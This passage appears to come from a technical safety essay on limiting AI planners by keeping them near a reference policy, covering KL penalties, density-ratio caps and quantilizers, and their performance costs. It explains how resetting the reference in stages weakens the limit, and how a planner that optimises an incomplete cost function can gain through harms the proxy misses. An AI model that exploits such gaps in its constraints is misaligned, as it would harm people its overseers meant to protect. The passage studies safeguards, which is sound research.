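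Developers can also replace the fixed model with the current one so that the reward can keep rising. If training converges before each reset, the result after $n$ stages is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{nr/\beta}$. The penalty relative to the original model falls from $\beta$ to $\beta/n$, just as $K$ MPPI updates without a refit lower the temperature to $\tau/K$. If one stage can make a response ten times as likely, four stages can make it 10,000 times as likely. The *BOND* experiment with a moving starting point is an example.

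### The price of staying near a reference

A fixed reference passes on the faults of its source, and the planner can make them more likely by a factor of up to the density-ratio cap. Designers can delete the dangerous examples they recognise, but the guarantee was supposed to cover harms that nobody had listed. To cover those, the demonstrations must properly show whatever the teacher leaves out of the instructions, a condition Carey makes explicit.

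Demonstrations may also cover too little. A density-ratio cap limits good actions as well as bad ones, so an action with probability $a$ under the reference can have probability at most $Ma$ afterwards. If a box is thrown in the wheeled robot's path and the demonstrators brake in only one of 1,000 comparable situations, a planner with $M = 10$ can brake at most 1 percent of the time, however bad the collision is under $J$. To brake every time, it needs a reference that brakes at least a tenth of the time in that state. A useful reference therefore has to depend on the state, but demonstrations are scarcest for rare emergencies.

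The broader objection is that such limits make a system uncompetitive. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that limiting optimisation will reduce performance too much.

How much performance a planner loses by staying close to its reference depends on how the reference's performance is distributed. If the scores of the reference's plans follow a bell curve, lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes a quantilizer's guarantee a hundred times weaker but less than doubles its improvement over the average. For routine driving or assembly work, where the demonstrators are already competent, mild selection gives much of the benefit. The loss is much more serious for tasks that the demonstrators can hardly do. If one reference plan in a million succeeds, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ succeeds at most once in 100,000 attempts.

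A limit does not always reduce performance. With an imperfect learned model, Mishra and colleagues' restricted planner did better in reality than the unrestricted ones, because much of the unrestricted planners' gain existed only in the model. This argument weakens as models improve. A planner with a perfect model but an incomplete cost function would achieve real improvements on that cost function by leaving the reference, and some of those improvements might come from harm the cost function omits.

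The remaining option is to improve the reference in stages. Starting from plans that succeed once in a million attempts, six rounds of selection with $q = 0.1$ could in principle reach reliable success. If people measure the hidden cost after each round and stop when it is too high, the upper bound on the hidden cost in the next round is ten times the last measured value, instead of a million times the first. The added work is in these measurements, which have to detect the harm that the proxy missed.
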